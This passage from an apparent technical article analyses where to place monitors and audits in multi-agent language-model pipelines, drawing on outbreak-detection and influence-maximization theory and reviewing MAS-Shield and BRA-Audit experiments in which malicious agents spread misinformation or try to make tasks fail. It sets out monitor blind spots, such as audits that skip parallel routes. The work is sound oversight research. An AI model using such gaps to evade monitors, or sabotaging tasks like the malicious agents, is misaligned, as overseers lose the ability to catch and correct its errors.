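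A rough calculation also does more harm for some objectives than for others. Weis, Hébert-Dufresne and Young (2025), in *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops*, tested a fast method that treats parts of a network as independent when they are not. On a small social network with many short loops, the method overestimated outbreaks, but its rankings of which nodes to vaccinate stayed close to those from full simulations. At high infection probabilities, however, its rankings of which nodes would spread infection most ran opposite to the correct order, because it exaggerated outbreaks from peripheral nodes the most.

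### The 2007 study of outbreak detection

*Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* by Leskovec, Krause and colleagues (2007) is the classic treatment of sensor placement, and it also introduced a faster, "lazy" form of the greedy algorithm. It considers where to put sensors in a city's water pipes to detect contamination, and which blogs to read to learn of important stories early. It treats these as the same problem because in both, something spreads through a network and an observer can watch only some of the nodes.

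The paper scores a placement by how much it reduces a penalty. If scenario i occurs with probability P(i), and the first sensor detects it at time T(i,S), then the value of the set of sensors S is

R(S) = Σᵢ P(i) [cᵢ(∞) − cᵢ(T(i,S))],

where cᵢ(t) is the penalty for detecting the scenario at time t and cᵢ(∞) is the penalty for missing it. Three choices of penalty give three objectives:

- For detection likelihood, the penalty is 1 if no sensor detects the outbreak and 0 otherwise.
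- For detection time, it is the delay before detection, up to a fixed maximum.
- For population affected, it is the number of people or blogs that the outbreak reaches before a sensor detects it.

The researchers tested the method on a model of a real water network and a large collection of blog posts. In the water network, optimizing for the population affected concentrated sensors in densely populated areas, while optimizing for detection likelihood spread them across the city. Choosing the blogs with the most links to others, a simple form of degree centrality, did clearly worse than optimizing the placement directly. Because centrality is calculated for each blog separately, several of the top-scoring blogs can pick up the same stories.

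The population-affected objective assumes that an alarm ends the outbreak everywhere. A monitor that corrects one output and lets the pipeline continue protects only the agents downstream of it. If a monitor on the Writer stops the whole run instead, it also prevents the Executor from using a bad account number that came directly from Researcher C. The number of contaminated outputs it prevents rises from 0.73 to 0.81. But stopping the run also stops sound work, so a false alarm does more harm.

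### Early detection and likely detection

The Writer and the Executor have almost the same chance of receiving an error, but errors reach the Writer sooner. Suppose the pipeline runs in four stages: the Planner, the researchers, the Writer and the Executor. The delay is the number of stages between the error and the monitored output. The last column of the next table counts a missed error as a delay of three stages, just as Weis and colleagues give missed outbreaks a fixed long delay.

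| Monitored agent | Chance of detection | Average delay when detected | Average delay, counting misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.17 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Any one researcher | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Writer | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.90 |
| Executor | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.15 |

A monitor on the Planner detects the Planner's own errors at once but misses all others. An overseer who considered only how quickly a monitor detects the errors it catches would therefore choose the Planner, even though a monitor there is the least likely to detect an error.

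*Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology* (Holme, 2018) found similar reversals in 38 sets of recorded contacts between people. The study compared the frequency of detection, the time to detection when an outbreak is detected, and the time until an outbreak is either detected or dies out. At some infection rates, these measures ranked people very differently. Holme recommends frequency of detection for tracking an epidemic accurately, time to detection when early warning is valuable in itself, such as for a head start on a vaccine, and time to detection or extinction for ending outbreaks quickly.

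Detecting a problem early matters more than having a higher chance of detecting it when damage builds up along the way. For example, an agent may send emails or delete files before the final step, or a late repair may require many agents to repeat their work. The higher chance of detection matters more if nothing irreversible happens until the end and the system can hold the final action while someone checks it.

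A late check is of little use if nobody can act on it. Singh and Pawar found that 60.7% of wrong figures survived with no check, 58.4% with a single check after the last agent, and 16.2% with checks after every hand-off. They attribute the difference between the single check and the repeated checks to timing. But the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks were more numerous and passed corrections to the next agent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against detection without correction than against late checking. A final check that could block the report or send it back might have done much better.

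Central positions often provide earlier warnings, even when the observer has no map of the network. *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks* (Christakis and Fowler, 2010) tracked the 2009 flu outbreak at Harvard among randomly chosen students and among friends named by randomly chosen students. People named as friends tend to be more central, and flu reached them about two weeks earlier. The equivalent in a pipeline is to pick a random agent and monitor one of its readers. In the six-agent pipeline, this detects an error with an average probability of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for monitoring a random agent. Choosing an agent that the random agent reads would instead move the monitor upstream, where fewer errors arrive.

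A few well-placed monitors can catch most large outbreaks but miss small ones. In a study of cattle movements between more than 170,000 farms and other premises, *Optimizing surveillance for livestock disease spreading through animal movements* (2012) reports that monitoring 15 premises would detect over 55% of simulated outbreaks that reached more than ten premises, and monitoring 32 would detect over 75%. The monitored premises were poor at detecting outbreaks smaller than about five to ten premises. Missing small outbreaks is acceptable if harm grows with the size of the outbreak, but in a pipeline it may not. If a wrong account number passes directly from Researcher C to the Executor, it contaminates only two agents, but the Executor still sends the money to the wrong place.

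### Agents that make errors at different rates

The calculations so far assume that every agent is equally likely to make an error. An overseer can drop this assumption, and the assumption that all contaminated outputs are equally harmful, by using a weighted objective:

f(S) = Σₛ q(s) Σᵤ h(u) [r(s,u) − r_S(s,u)].

Here q(s) is the probability that the error begins at agent s, and h(u) is the harm done if agent u is contaminated. The probability that an error at s contaminates u is r(s,u) without monitors and r_S(s,u) with monitors at S.

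The best position can depend on q. If the Planner is more than about 1.3 times as likely to err as each of the other agents, monitoring it prevents more contamination than monitoring the Writer. If each researcher is three times as likely to err as each of the other three agents, the Writer stays first at 0.72, Researcher C is second at 0.60, and the Planner drops to last at 0.29.

Agents in the same pipeline often make mistakes at very different rates. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined sentences from agents in systems that write research reports, looking for claims that were unfaithful to their sources or badly cited. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 70.8% of the researcher's sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 22.0% of the planner's. The comparison somewhat favours the planner because the study did not count its missing citations as mistakes.

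An agent's title is a poor guide to its error rate. In another system in the same study, the researcher made mistakes in 46.6% of its sampled sentences, compared with 0.9% for an agent that summarized search results. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found a similar contrast between stages of work. Reviewers marked errors in 2.9% of retrieval steps, 60.5% of decision-making steps and 51.8% of the steps that produced the final answer. A "researcher" that interprets documents may therefore err much more often than one that only fetches them.

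The model behind the agent matters too. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), GPT-4o introduced an error in 11.02% of cases as the planner on a code-generation benchmark, while a Gemini model did so in less than 1%. Both models are now old, and error rates varied widely by task. But a tenfold difference is enough to move the planner into or out of first place, so an overseer should recalculate where to place the monitor after changing a model.

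In the objective, q is the rate at which each agent introduces errors, including those that later agents correct. Records of past failures don't measure this rate. An agent can be responsible for many failures because it errs often or because its errors tend to ruin the result. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to the responsible agent, attributes 18–29% of failures to orchestrators and planners. An overseer who used these shares as q and then multiplied by how far each agent's errors travel would count the errors' effect on the result twice.

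Monitors also miss errors, and may miss more at some positions than at others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how often a verifier accepts the errors a particular worker actually makes. If a single monitor catches a fixed share of the errors at its position, the overseer can multiply the interception figure by that share. With equal error rates, a monitor on the Writer is better than a perfect one on the Planner only if it catches at least 80% of the errors it sees. A list of questions may well be easier to check than a choice of supplier that draws on three sets of findings.

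### When only some actions do harm

In the parts-ordering pipeline, a bad draft does little harm if nobody acts on it. If only the Executor's order can do harm, the overseer should monitor the Executor. Without a monitor, an error contaminates the order with probability 0.51. A perfect monitor on the Planner reduces this to 0.44, one on Researcher C to 0.37, and one on the Writer to 0.29. A perfect monitor on the Executor reduces it to zero.

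The Executor can be the best agent to monitor even when other contaminated outputs do some harm. With equal error rates, it is a better choice than the Writer once a bad order is about 1.8 times as harmful as any other contaminated output. For a company that could lose its payment, the ratio is probably much higher.

This result depends on the monitor checking the order before it goes out and having enough information to judge it. A monitor that sees only the order might accept a wrong account number because it looks like a valid one. To catch the error, the monitor would need access to the supplier's record. A check at the end is also less useful for finding the source of the fault. If it blocks the order, the company still has no machine part until the agents redo the work.

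Other agents may also be able to act. If Researcher C can email suppliers, it could mistakenly reveal confidential information before the Writer or the Executor starts. The overseer would then have to give Researcher C's output its own harm weight or monitor its emails separately. The objective also averages over sources, so it suits accidental errors better than attacks by someone who can choose where to begin.

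## The greedy algorithm and what its guarantee covers

Two monitors can catch many of the same errors, so an overseer placing several has to compare sets of agents as well as individual scores. In the parts-ordering pipeline, with every arrow at 0.5 and each agent equally likely to make the error, the Writer and the Executor each receive 51% of errors, but monitoring both detects only 73%. The number of possible sets grows quickly with the size of the pipeline, and the greedy algorithm is the standard way to avoid checking them all. It places monitors one at a time, each where its marginal gain is largest, and never moves a monitor it has already placed.

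### Greedy on the six-agent pipeline

The table shows the greedy algorithm's choices when the objective is detection.

| Step | Agent added | Marginal gain | Share of errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 2 | Executor | 0.220 | 0.733 |
| 3 | Researcher A | 0.103 | 0.836 |
| 4 | Researcher B | 0.096 | 0.932 |
| 5 | Researcher C | 0.047 | 0.979 |
| 6 | Planner | 0.021 | 1.000 |

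Researchers A and B tie at the third step, so their order is arbitrary. A monitor on Researcher C alone would detect as many errors as a monitor on A or B alone. The algorithm picks C later because errors that begin at C can reach both the Writer and the Executor, so the monitors there already catch 75% of them, compared with 50% of the errors that begin at A or B.

The Writer and the Executor are the best of the 15 possible pairs, and checking every larger set shows that the greedy algorithm finds the best set at each budget. Some centrality measures do much worse. Monitors on the two agents with the highest betweenness, the Writer and Researcher C, detect 62% of errors. Monitors on the two with the highest out-degree, the Planner and Researcher C, detect only 33%, because an error that begins anywhere else never reaches either agent. In-degree happens to pick the same pair as the greedy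 algorithm.

If the objective is interception, the greedy algorithm again places the first monitor on the Writer but puts the second on the Planner instead. With the Writer already monitored, a perfect monitor on the Planner prevents another 0.46 contaminated outputs, compared with 0.29 for one on the Executor. Monitoring both the Writer and the Planner prevents 1.19 of the 1.94 contaminated outputs expected without monitors, which is also the best result for any pair.

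### The proof of the 63% guarantee

The greedy algorithm could do badly in a larger pipeline, because an early choice may look poor once later monitors are in place. A theorem limits the loss if the objective f is zero with no monitors, never falls when a monitor is added (monotonicity), and is submodular. Submodularity means that adding a new monitor to a set never raises f by more than adding it to a subset would. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) gives an equivalent definition that is often easier to use in proofs: f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for every pair of sets S and T.

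Let S* be the best set of k monitors, let OPT be its value, and let Sᵢ be greedy's set after i steps. The proof compares what greedy gains at each step with what it still lacks:

1. Adding all of S* to Sᵢ gives a set worth at least OPT, because extra monitors never lower f.
2. Add the members of S* one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would have added to Sᵢ directly. Greedy's next choice adds at least as much as any of them would. If g is the gain from that choice, then OPT ≤ f(Sᵢ) + k × g.
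3. Rearranging gives g ≥ (OPT − f(Sᵢ)) / k. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between greedy and the best set.
4. The gap starts at OPT and shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − 1/k at each of k steps, which gives

f(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × OPT.

The greedy algorithm guarantees 100% of the best value for one monitor, 75% for two, 70% for three and 68% for four. As the budget grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this worst-case bound in 1978. The survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that greedy is exactly optimal when the gains simply add up, which for detection would mean that no error reaches two of the candidate agents.

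The inequality in step 2 holds for any set of monitors, so an overseer can use it to get a better guarantee for a particular pipeline. With only the Writer monitored, detection is 0.513, and the two largest marginal gains are 0.220 and 0.107, so no pair can detect more than 0.513 + 0.220 + 0.107 = 0.840 of the errors. Greedy's pair detects 0.733, so the overseer knows, without scoring any other pair, that it detects at least 87% as many errors as the best pair.

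### Why detection and spread qualify

Detection is submodular no matter how errors spread. In any run, an error reaches some set of agents, and the monitors detect it if at least one of those agents is monitored. A new monitor helps only in runs where it would catch an error that the existing monitors would miss, and having more existing monitors never increases the number of such runs. Averaging over runs preserves submodularity, because a sum of submodular functions with non-negative weights is also submodular. An overseer could replace the model of how errors spread with records of past runs, each listing the agents that an error reached.

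The argument for spread is similar. An overseer might want to maximize spread to find the k agents whose errors together would do the most damage. Kempe and colleagues choose all the live arrows at random in advance, as in the independent cascade. For any one such choice, each source reaches a fixed set of agents, and the spread of several sources is the size of the union of their sets. A new source adds only the agents that the others don't already reach. In the six-agent pipeline, Researcher A has a spread of 1.75 on its own but adds only 0.70 if the Planner is already a source.

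In the linear threshold model, the spread would not always be submodular if the overseer knew each agent's exact threshold. For example, a Writer that gives its three inputs equal weight and has a threshold of 0.5 needs two contaminated inputs, so the second adds more to the spread than the first. Diminishing returns appear only after averaging over all possible thresholds. Kempe and colleagues prove this with the other kind of draw, in which at most one of each agent's incoming arrows is live.

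They also conjectured that a much wider class of rules would qualify, and Mossel and Roch (2009) proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. If every agent's acceptance function in the general threshold model is monotone and submodular, so is the spread over the whole network. An overseer can therefore check the agents one at a time. When only the number of contaminated inputs matters, each additional one must raise the probability of acceptance by no more than the previous one did. A Writer that accepts with probability 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 given zero, one, two and three contaminated researchers would pass this check, even though these numbers need not fit either standard model.

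The proof also holds if the overseer gives contaminated agents different harm weights, or scores the damage with any other monotone submodular function of the final set of contaminated agents. An objective of a different form, such as the unchecked exposure that *BRA-Audit* minimizes, needs its own proof.

### Why no fast algorithm can promise more

Finding the best set is NP-hard under both standard models, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Kempe and colleagues show this for the independent cascade by translating a known hard problem, set cover, into a problem about spread. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k sets from a given list together contain every item. They make one node for each set and one for each item, and draw an arrow with probability 1 from each set to each of its items. Choosing k sources that contaminate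 every item is then the same as solving set cover. Because detection is spread on the reversed graph, choosing the best detectors is just as hard.

According to Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that an algorithm that can only evaluate f on chosen sets needs exponentially many evaluations to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum. In 1998, Feige proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than this for coverage problems, which include detection, unless P = NP. Both results concern the worst case, and greedy often does better on a particular graph.

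Filmus and colleagues also show that the limit is less strict when the budget is a fixed share of the agents. A more complicated algorithm than greedy can guarantee 68% of the best value if the overseer can monitor a quarter of the agents, and 75% if it can monitor half. These guarantees are only slightly better than 63%, and greedy already matches them when there are only a few monitors.

### Estimation and speed

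The theorem assumes that the greedy algorithm uses the exact value of every set it evaluates. Kempe and colleagues show that, for any small loss ε, sufficiently accurate estimates from simulation still guarantee an overseer at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best value.

The six-agent pipeline shows why small estimation errors often do little harm. The Writer's chance of detecting an error is 0.5130 and the Executor's is 0.5124. Simulating 10,000 runs would estimate each to within about one percentage point, so it could easily rank them in the wrong order. Distinguishing them reliably would take several million runs. But if greedy starts with the Executor by mistake, it adds the Writer next and ends up with the same pair. When two agents have nearly equal marginal gains, choosing the wrong one reduces the gain at that step only slightly.

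Simulation is slow when there are many agents to compare at every step. The lazy form of greedy that Leskovec, Krause and colleagues introduced in 2007 avoids many of the comparisons:

1. Calculate every agent's gain with no other monitors, sort the agents by gain, and place a monitor on the top one.
2. Keep the old gains of the others. By submodularity, an agent's gain can only stay the same or fall as monitors are added, so each old gain is an upper limit on the new one.
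3. Recalculate the gain of the agent now at the top. If it is still at least as large as the next agent's old gain, choose this agent without recalculating the rest. Otherwise, sort the list again and repeat this step.

After the first monitor goes on the Writer, the Executor's gain falls from 0.512 to 0.220. The researchers' old gains of 0.25 are higher than that, so the algorithm has to recalculate them, but it can skip the Planner, whose old gain was 0.167. This saves one calculation out of five. The saving is usually much greater in a large graph, where most agents have gains far below the highest, although in the worst case there is none.

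Reverse sampling reduces the computing time of the simulations themselves. Borgs and colleagues collect all their samples at the start. Each sample lists the nodes that would have influenced one randomly chosen node. Greedy then picks the node that appears on the most lists, discards those lists, and repeats until it has k nodes. The running time is roughly proportional to k times the size of the graph, whereas earlier methods with a comparable guarantee had an additional factor of the number of nodes. The basic version succeeds with probability at least 3/5, but it can detect a failure, so repeating it makes success as likely as the user wants.

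For good detectors, the overseer can make the lists by simulating errors forwards and then run greedy on them in the same way.

### Greedy compared with centrality on large networks

Kempe and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with centrality scores on their coauthorship network of physicists. They chose up to 30 sources and measured how many people became active. In the linear threshold model, the greedy algorithm's sources activated about 18% more people than those with the highest degree, and over 40% more than those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The network was too large to find the best possible set, so the experiment doesn't show how close the greedy algorithm came to it.

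Centrality did worse because many of the most central people were close to one another and influenced the same people. The problem was greatest in an independent cascade where each joint paper gave a 10% chance of transmission. A single well-chosen source activated almost a quarter of the network, but additional central sources added hardly anyone. With more than 12 sources, even random choices did better than either centrality measure, because they sometimes reached parts of the network that the first source had missed.

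These margins are for choosing spreaders in a social network where influence can run both ways along every connection. Research on limiting misinformation is closer to monitor placement. The problem there is to choose which accounts a social network should block so that a false story from known sources reaches as few people as possible. Blocking an account corresponds to putting a perfect monitor on an agent.

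Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking*, tested this on eight real networks, with ten random sources and at least 20 blocked accounts. On a Facebook network, blocking the 20 accounts with the highest out-degree left an expected spread of 16.03, barely better than the 16.06 from blocking random accounts. Greedy reduced it to 11.72, including the ten sources, which cannot be blocked. On a network of email users, out-degree did almost as well as greedy. The expected spread was 355 with random choices, 230 with out-degree and 221 with greedy.

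The greedy algorithm had an advantage in these tests because it used the identities of the source accounts, and out-degree does not. An overseer may not know where an error will begin. They would then have to average over possible sources, which may make a well-connected position more valuable.

### Interception can have increasing returns

Monitors that block errors can be worth more together than separately, so interception is not submodular. Suppose the Planner makes a mistake that only the user could recognize, so monitoring the Planner wouldn't help, and every arrow transmits the mistake with certainty. A monitor on Researcher A protects only A's output, because the Writer still receives the mistake from B and C. Adding a monitor on B protects only B's output. Adding a third on C protects C, the Writer and the Executor, so the marginal gains are 1, 1 and 3.

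Greedy can miss this combination because it considers only the gain from the next monitor. Suppose a contaminated order from the Executor counts as 1.1 and every other contaminated output counts as 1. The first monitor then gains 1.1 at the Executor and 1 anywhere else, so greedy starts with the Executor. Each of the next two monitors adds exactly 1 wherever it is placed, for a total of 3.1. Monitoring all three researchers would protect outputs worth 5.1. Greedy gets 61% of the best value, while the theorem would guarantee at least 70% for three monitors if the objective were submodular.

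The effect is weaker under the ordinary assumptions of a 0.5 transmission probability and an equal chance of error at each agent. A monitor on Researcher C prevents 0.50 contaminated outputs on its own and 0.53 if A and B already have monitors. Greedy still finds a best set for interception at every budget under these assumptions. Without submodularity, the theorem doesn't apply, but greedy may still work well. Lazy evaluation becomes risky, because an agent's gain can rise above its old value and the algorithm could skip the agent that has become most valuable.

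In *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*, Chen and Wang (2026) attribute this to targets that can stay reachable when either of two nodes is removed but not when both are. In one of their examples, a source feeds two middle nodes, which both feed a third node, and that node feeds a fourth. Removing one middle node saves one node on average if the other is still there, and 1.5 if it is already gone.

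Dutta and colleagues discuss a way to measure how far an objective is from being submodular. For two sets of monitors S and T with no members in common, the sum of the gains from adding each member of T to S separately is divided by the gain from adding them all together. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest such value over all choices of S and T. The greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is the usual 63% when γ is 1.

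In the example with certain transmission, before the extra weight on the Executor, γ is 0.5. If A already has a monitor, B and C would each add 1 separately but 4 together, so the guarantee falls to 39%. If another 100 agents read the Writer's draft, B and C would still each add 1 separately, but 104 together. γ then falls to about 0.02, and the guarantee to about 2%. *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that, for networks in general, this kind of analysis gives no useful guarantee for greedy when the goal is to block a cascade.

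The problem itself is also harder. Xie and colleagues prove that it is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case. Researchers have developed several partial remedies:

- Xie and colleagues' variant of greedy first blocks nodes that the sources feed directly, then tries to replace each one with something better. With three monitors and an error at the Planner, it would start with Researchers A, B and C, which is the best set in the example above.
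- Wang, Wu and colleagues replace the objective with two submodular ones, one that is never higher than the true value and one that is never lower. Greedy has its usual guarantee on each of these. They then compare the resulting sets, along with one from a faster heuristic, on the true objective. The overall guarantee depends on how close the bounds are to the true value for the network in question.
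- Chen and Wang choose blockers with one group of samples and use fresh samples to estimate both how good the chosen set is and how good the best set could be. Fresh samples matter because a set that looked best in the first group may have done so partly by luck. If the two estimates are too far apart, the method draws more samples.

In the second and third approaches, the lower bound counts an output as protected only if at least one of the monitors would have protected it alone. If A, B and C are monitored and transmission is certain, the bound is 3, while the true value is 5. The bound is therefore loosest in pipelines with many parallel routes, where protecting an output most often requires several monitors together.

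The variant that Xie and colleagues propose was nearly optimal on networks small enough to check. They took groups of 100 nodes from an email network, chose ten sources at random, and compared the variant with the best set of up to four blockers. With four blockers, the best set left an expected spread of 11.889 nodes and the variant left 11.903, about 0.1% more. Both totals include the ten sources, which count whatever anyone blocks, so the percentage difference looks slightly smaller than it should. Without the sources, the variant's expected spread was 0.7% above the minimum. That is still very close, but errors rarely spread far in these tests, so there may have been few cases in which stopping them took more than one blocker.

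### S-shaped adoption

Agents that need to hear a claim from several sources create increasing returns even for spread. For example, the Writer that accepts a claim only when two of the three researchers assert it fails Mossel and Roch's condition, because its acceptance probability rises by 0 with the first contaminated researcher, 1 with the second and 0 with the third. Any S-shaped adoption curve fails in the same way, because its steepest part comes after a flatter one. Banerjee and Moghaddas found such curves in small language models, so this is also a practical concern.

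The same rule also changes when monitors need to work together. Suppose again that the Planner's mistake reaches all three researchers and that every other arrow always transmits it. A monitor on Researcher A protects only A's output, a gain of 1, because the Writer still receives the mistake from B and C. Adding a monitor on C protects C and leaves the Writer with only one contaminated input, which also protects the Writer and the Executor, for a gain of 3. Two monitors are enough to stop the mistake here, while the independent cascade needed three, but the greedy algorithm still doesn't account for the benefit of the pair when it places the first.

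In the worst case, almost all of the 63% guarantee is lost. Kempe and colleagues prove that, when agents can have fixed thresholds, it is NP-hard to find a set of sources whose spread is within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest possible, for any ε above 0. With n agents, the worst possible factor is n. Their proof takes the set-cover network and adds a very large group of nodes that become active only if every item is active. A set of sources that reaches every item activates the whole group, while one that misses a single item activates none of it and achieves only a tiny fraction of the largest spread.

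The guarantee for detection still holds under these rules because the argument for it doesn't depend on how errors spread. The only change is that the overseer has to simulate errors forwards, since the shortcut of reversing the graph no longer works. With the two-of-three Writer and the other arrows at 0.5, the greedy algorithm for detection chooses the Executor and then Researcher A. Together they detect 61% of errors, the most of any two monitors. Researcher A now needs its own monitor because its errors spread no further unless another researcher shares them.

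### When the guarantee matters

For a small pipeline, an overseer can find the best set by checking every possible one, so it doesn't need a guarantee. There are 1,820 ways to monitor four of 16 agents. Xie and colleagues' exhaustive search for the best four blockers compared about 2.6 million sets in 22 hours, while their variant of greedy took a third of a second. At the exhaustive search's rate, checking 1,820 sets would take about a minute. Exhaustive search would also find the best set for interception or S-shaped adoption, where greedy has no useful guarantee.

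Exhaustive search becomes impossible for large execution graphs. If a run has 2,000 steps and the overseer can inspect ten, there are about 2.8 × 10²⁶ possible sets. The greedy algorithm scores fewer than 20,000 sets. It may also be useful for small pipelines if the overseer has no trusted model and must test each placement by running the agents. Choosing four agents from 16 then requires testing 58 sets instead of 1,820. At 100 runs per set, that means 5,800 runs instead of 182,000. For detection alone, the overseer could avoid most of these runs by using the same recorded runs to score every set.

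Even where the theorem applies, the 63% guarantee can be weak, because it covers the benefit of the monitors and not the remaining harm. Suppose the best placement of many monitors would detect 95% of errors. Greedy is guaranteed to detect at least 60%, so it could miss 40%, eight times the 5% that the best placement would miss. An overseer who needs a very low rate of missed errors would get more reassurance from the bound for the particular pipeline, or from increasing the budget until the estimated rate is low enough. If monitors also differ in price, greedy needs a modified rule to keep any guarantee.

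The theorem compares the greedy algorithm's set with the best set under the overseer's model, so it gives no protection if the model is wrong. Suppose the overseer assumes an independent cascade with every arrow at 0.5 and monitors the Writer and the Executor, the best pair under that model, which should detect 73% of errors. If the Writer actually needs two researchers to agree, the pair detects only 51%, while monitoring the Executor and Researcher A would detect 61%. Running greedy for longer, simulating more errors or searching every pair would not reveal the mistake, because each would use the same wrong rule for the Writer. To find it, the overseer would have to put known errors into the real pipeline and compare the measured detection rate with the predicted one.

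## Experiments that placed monitors in agent systems

A calculated placement can be poor if its model of errors is wrong, so an overseer also needs evidence from working agents. Researchers have tested three methods for placing monitors in agent systems. MAS-Shield audits the most central agents. BRA-Audit chooses checkpoints that keep unchecked work from building up. AgentSoV chooses which outputs to record so that someone can trace a fault to its source. MAS-Shield and BRA-Audit beat random placement by 3 to 8 percentage points in most of the reported comparisons. Nobody has compared AgentSoV's placements with random ones.

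### Central agents and random agents

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, score each agent by adding three centrality measures:

score(v) = degree(v) + betweenness(v) + closeness(v).

They rescale each measure for the size of the network before adding it. The system then audits the top 30% of agents in four steps:

1. Three small language models read the agent's output, and each votes to pass it or escalate it. The output passes only if all three agree.
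2. If any of them escalates it, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote.
3. If the output is sound, the system assumes that the work leading up to it is sound too, and moves on to the next central agent.
4. If the output is bad, the system works upstream and checks each agent that contributed to it, until it reaches the previous central agent or the original request.

The assumption in step 3 is risky when a pipeline has several routes. If the Writer's draft passes, the system skips the researchers behind it, even though Researcher C may have sent a wrong account number directly to the Executor. The paper also gives two versions of step 4. The main text describes an upstream search for the agent at fault, but the pseudocode marks downstream agents for another audit, to find those that have already used the faulty agent's output.

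In the parts-ordering pipeline, the score depends on how the overseer treats the arrows' directions. If degree counts both incoming and outgoing arrows and closeness is harmonic, the Planner scores highest (1.40), followed by the Writer (1.10), Researcher C (1.07), Researchers A and B (0.72 each) and the Executor (0.40). Thirty percent of six agents is 1.8, so the overseer would monitor one or two. With every arrow at 0.5, the Planner and the Writer are the best pair for interception, but monitors on them detect only 58% of errors, compared with 73% for monitors on the Writer and the Executor.

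The researchers tested their method on six workers that answered commonsense questions and read one another's answers. One worker was malicious and spread misinformation, tried to divert the others from their roles, or attacked in other ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | No attack | Attack, no audits | Random agents audited | Central agents audited | All agents audited |
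|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 91.8 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Chain | 91.5 | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Tree | 90.7 | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Cycle | 88.9 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Complete | 90.9 | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

This pattern is expected from how the score is calculated. In a cycle or a complete graph, every agent has the same score, so choosing the "most central" agents is arbitrary. In the star, auditing central agents restored 96% of the accuracy lost to the attack, compared with 74% for random agents. If messages pass both ways, the hub of a six-agent star scores 3, the maximum, and the other five agents tie at about 0.76. The hub also ranks first on degree, betweenness or closeness alone, so the star result is not evidence that adding the three together helps.

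Random auditing restored between 74% and 96% of the lost accuracy, which is surprising because a random third of the workers would include the malicious one only a third of the time. The upstream search probably explains much of this, since auditing a worker that has accepted the malicious worker's answer can lead the system back to the source. The researchers would have had to test central and random placement without the search to separate its effect from that of placement. The paper also does not state how many agents the random condition audited.

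Wang and colleagues report no margins of error for these comparisons. On the cycle, auditing a few agents gave slightly higher accuracy than auditing all of them, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are noise. The 5-point gap on the star is much larger, but it comes from one set of questions. The full system still limited the damage in networks of 10, 20 and 40 agents, with up to 30% of them malicious, but the team did not repeat the comparison with random placement at those sizes.

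The argument for auditing only 30% of agents depends on the network having a few highly connected hubs, with most paths passing through at least one of them. A small pipeline may have no such hub. In a chain of six agents with two-way messages, the third and fourth score highest. If messages go only one way, monitors on those two agents can't detect a mistake by the fifth or sixth.

### Keeping unchecked work from building up

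BRA-Audit, by several of the same researchers, takes account of how long each agent has gone without an audit as well as where it sits. It works on the execution graph and gives each output u an exposure weight:

w(u) = gap(u) × D(u).

The gap is the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced u, and D(u) is the output's descendant count.

An output's unchecked context contains the output itself and every earlier output that can reach it without passing an audit point. If S is the set of audit points, the total exposure is

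J(S) = Σᵥ Σᵤ w(u), over each output v and every u in the unchecked context of v.

BRA-Audit places audit points greedily, each where it reduces J the most.

If each agent in the parts-ordering pipeline runs once and all the gaps are 1, the total exposure is 68. The Planner has a weight of 6 and appears in the contexts of five other agents, so auditing it removes 30. Auditing the Writer removes 8, and auditing any one researcher removes 6. The greedy rule therefore picks the Planner first and the Writer second.

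The time since an agent's last audit can change this order. If the Planner's gap is 1 but every other agent's gap is 4, auditing the Writer removes 32, which moves the Writer ahead of the Planner. Over a long run, the rule therefore rotates audits among agents, which a fixed centrality score would not do.

An audit of the Executor removes nothing, because no later agent reads its output, so the rule would never choose the Executor even though it is the only agent that acts on the outside world. Wang and colleagues therefore require an audit of the agent that produces the final result, and this audit counts towards the budget. Since each auditor reads back to the previous audit points, the final audit also ensures that some auditor reads every output leading to the answer. The placement of the other audits determines how early an auditor reads each output and how much text each auditor reads.

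The objective has increasing returns, because an audit point removes an earlier output from a context only if every path between them is then audited. Auditing Researcher C removes 6 on its own but 12 if the Writer is already audited. Together, the two audits cover both routes from the Planner to the Executor. Because of the increasing returns, the 63% guarantee does not apply, and the paper claims no other.

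The researchers made 20% of the agents malicious and told those agents to make the task fail. One test used 150 questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of hard reasoning problems, and another asked agents to develop research ideas together. Without audits, the attacks reduced the BBH score from 0.920 to 0.393 and the research score from 0.897 to 0.377. The next table shows how far audits restored the scores. Rework is the effort spent repeating rejected work, and token counts are in thousands.

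| Share of candidates audited | BBH score | BBH rework | BBH total tokens | Research score | Research rework | Research total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
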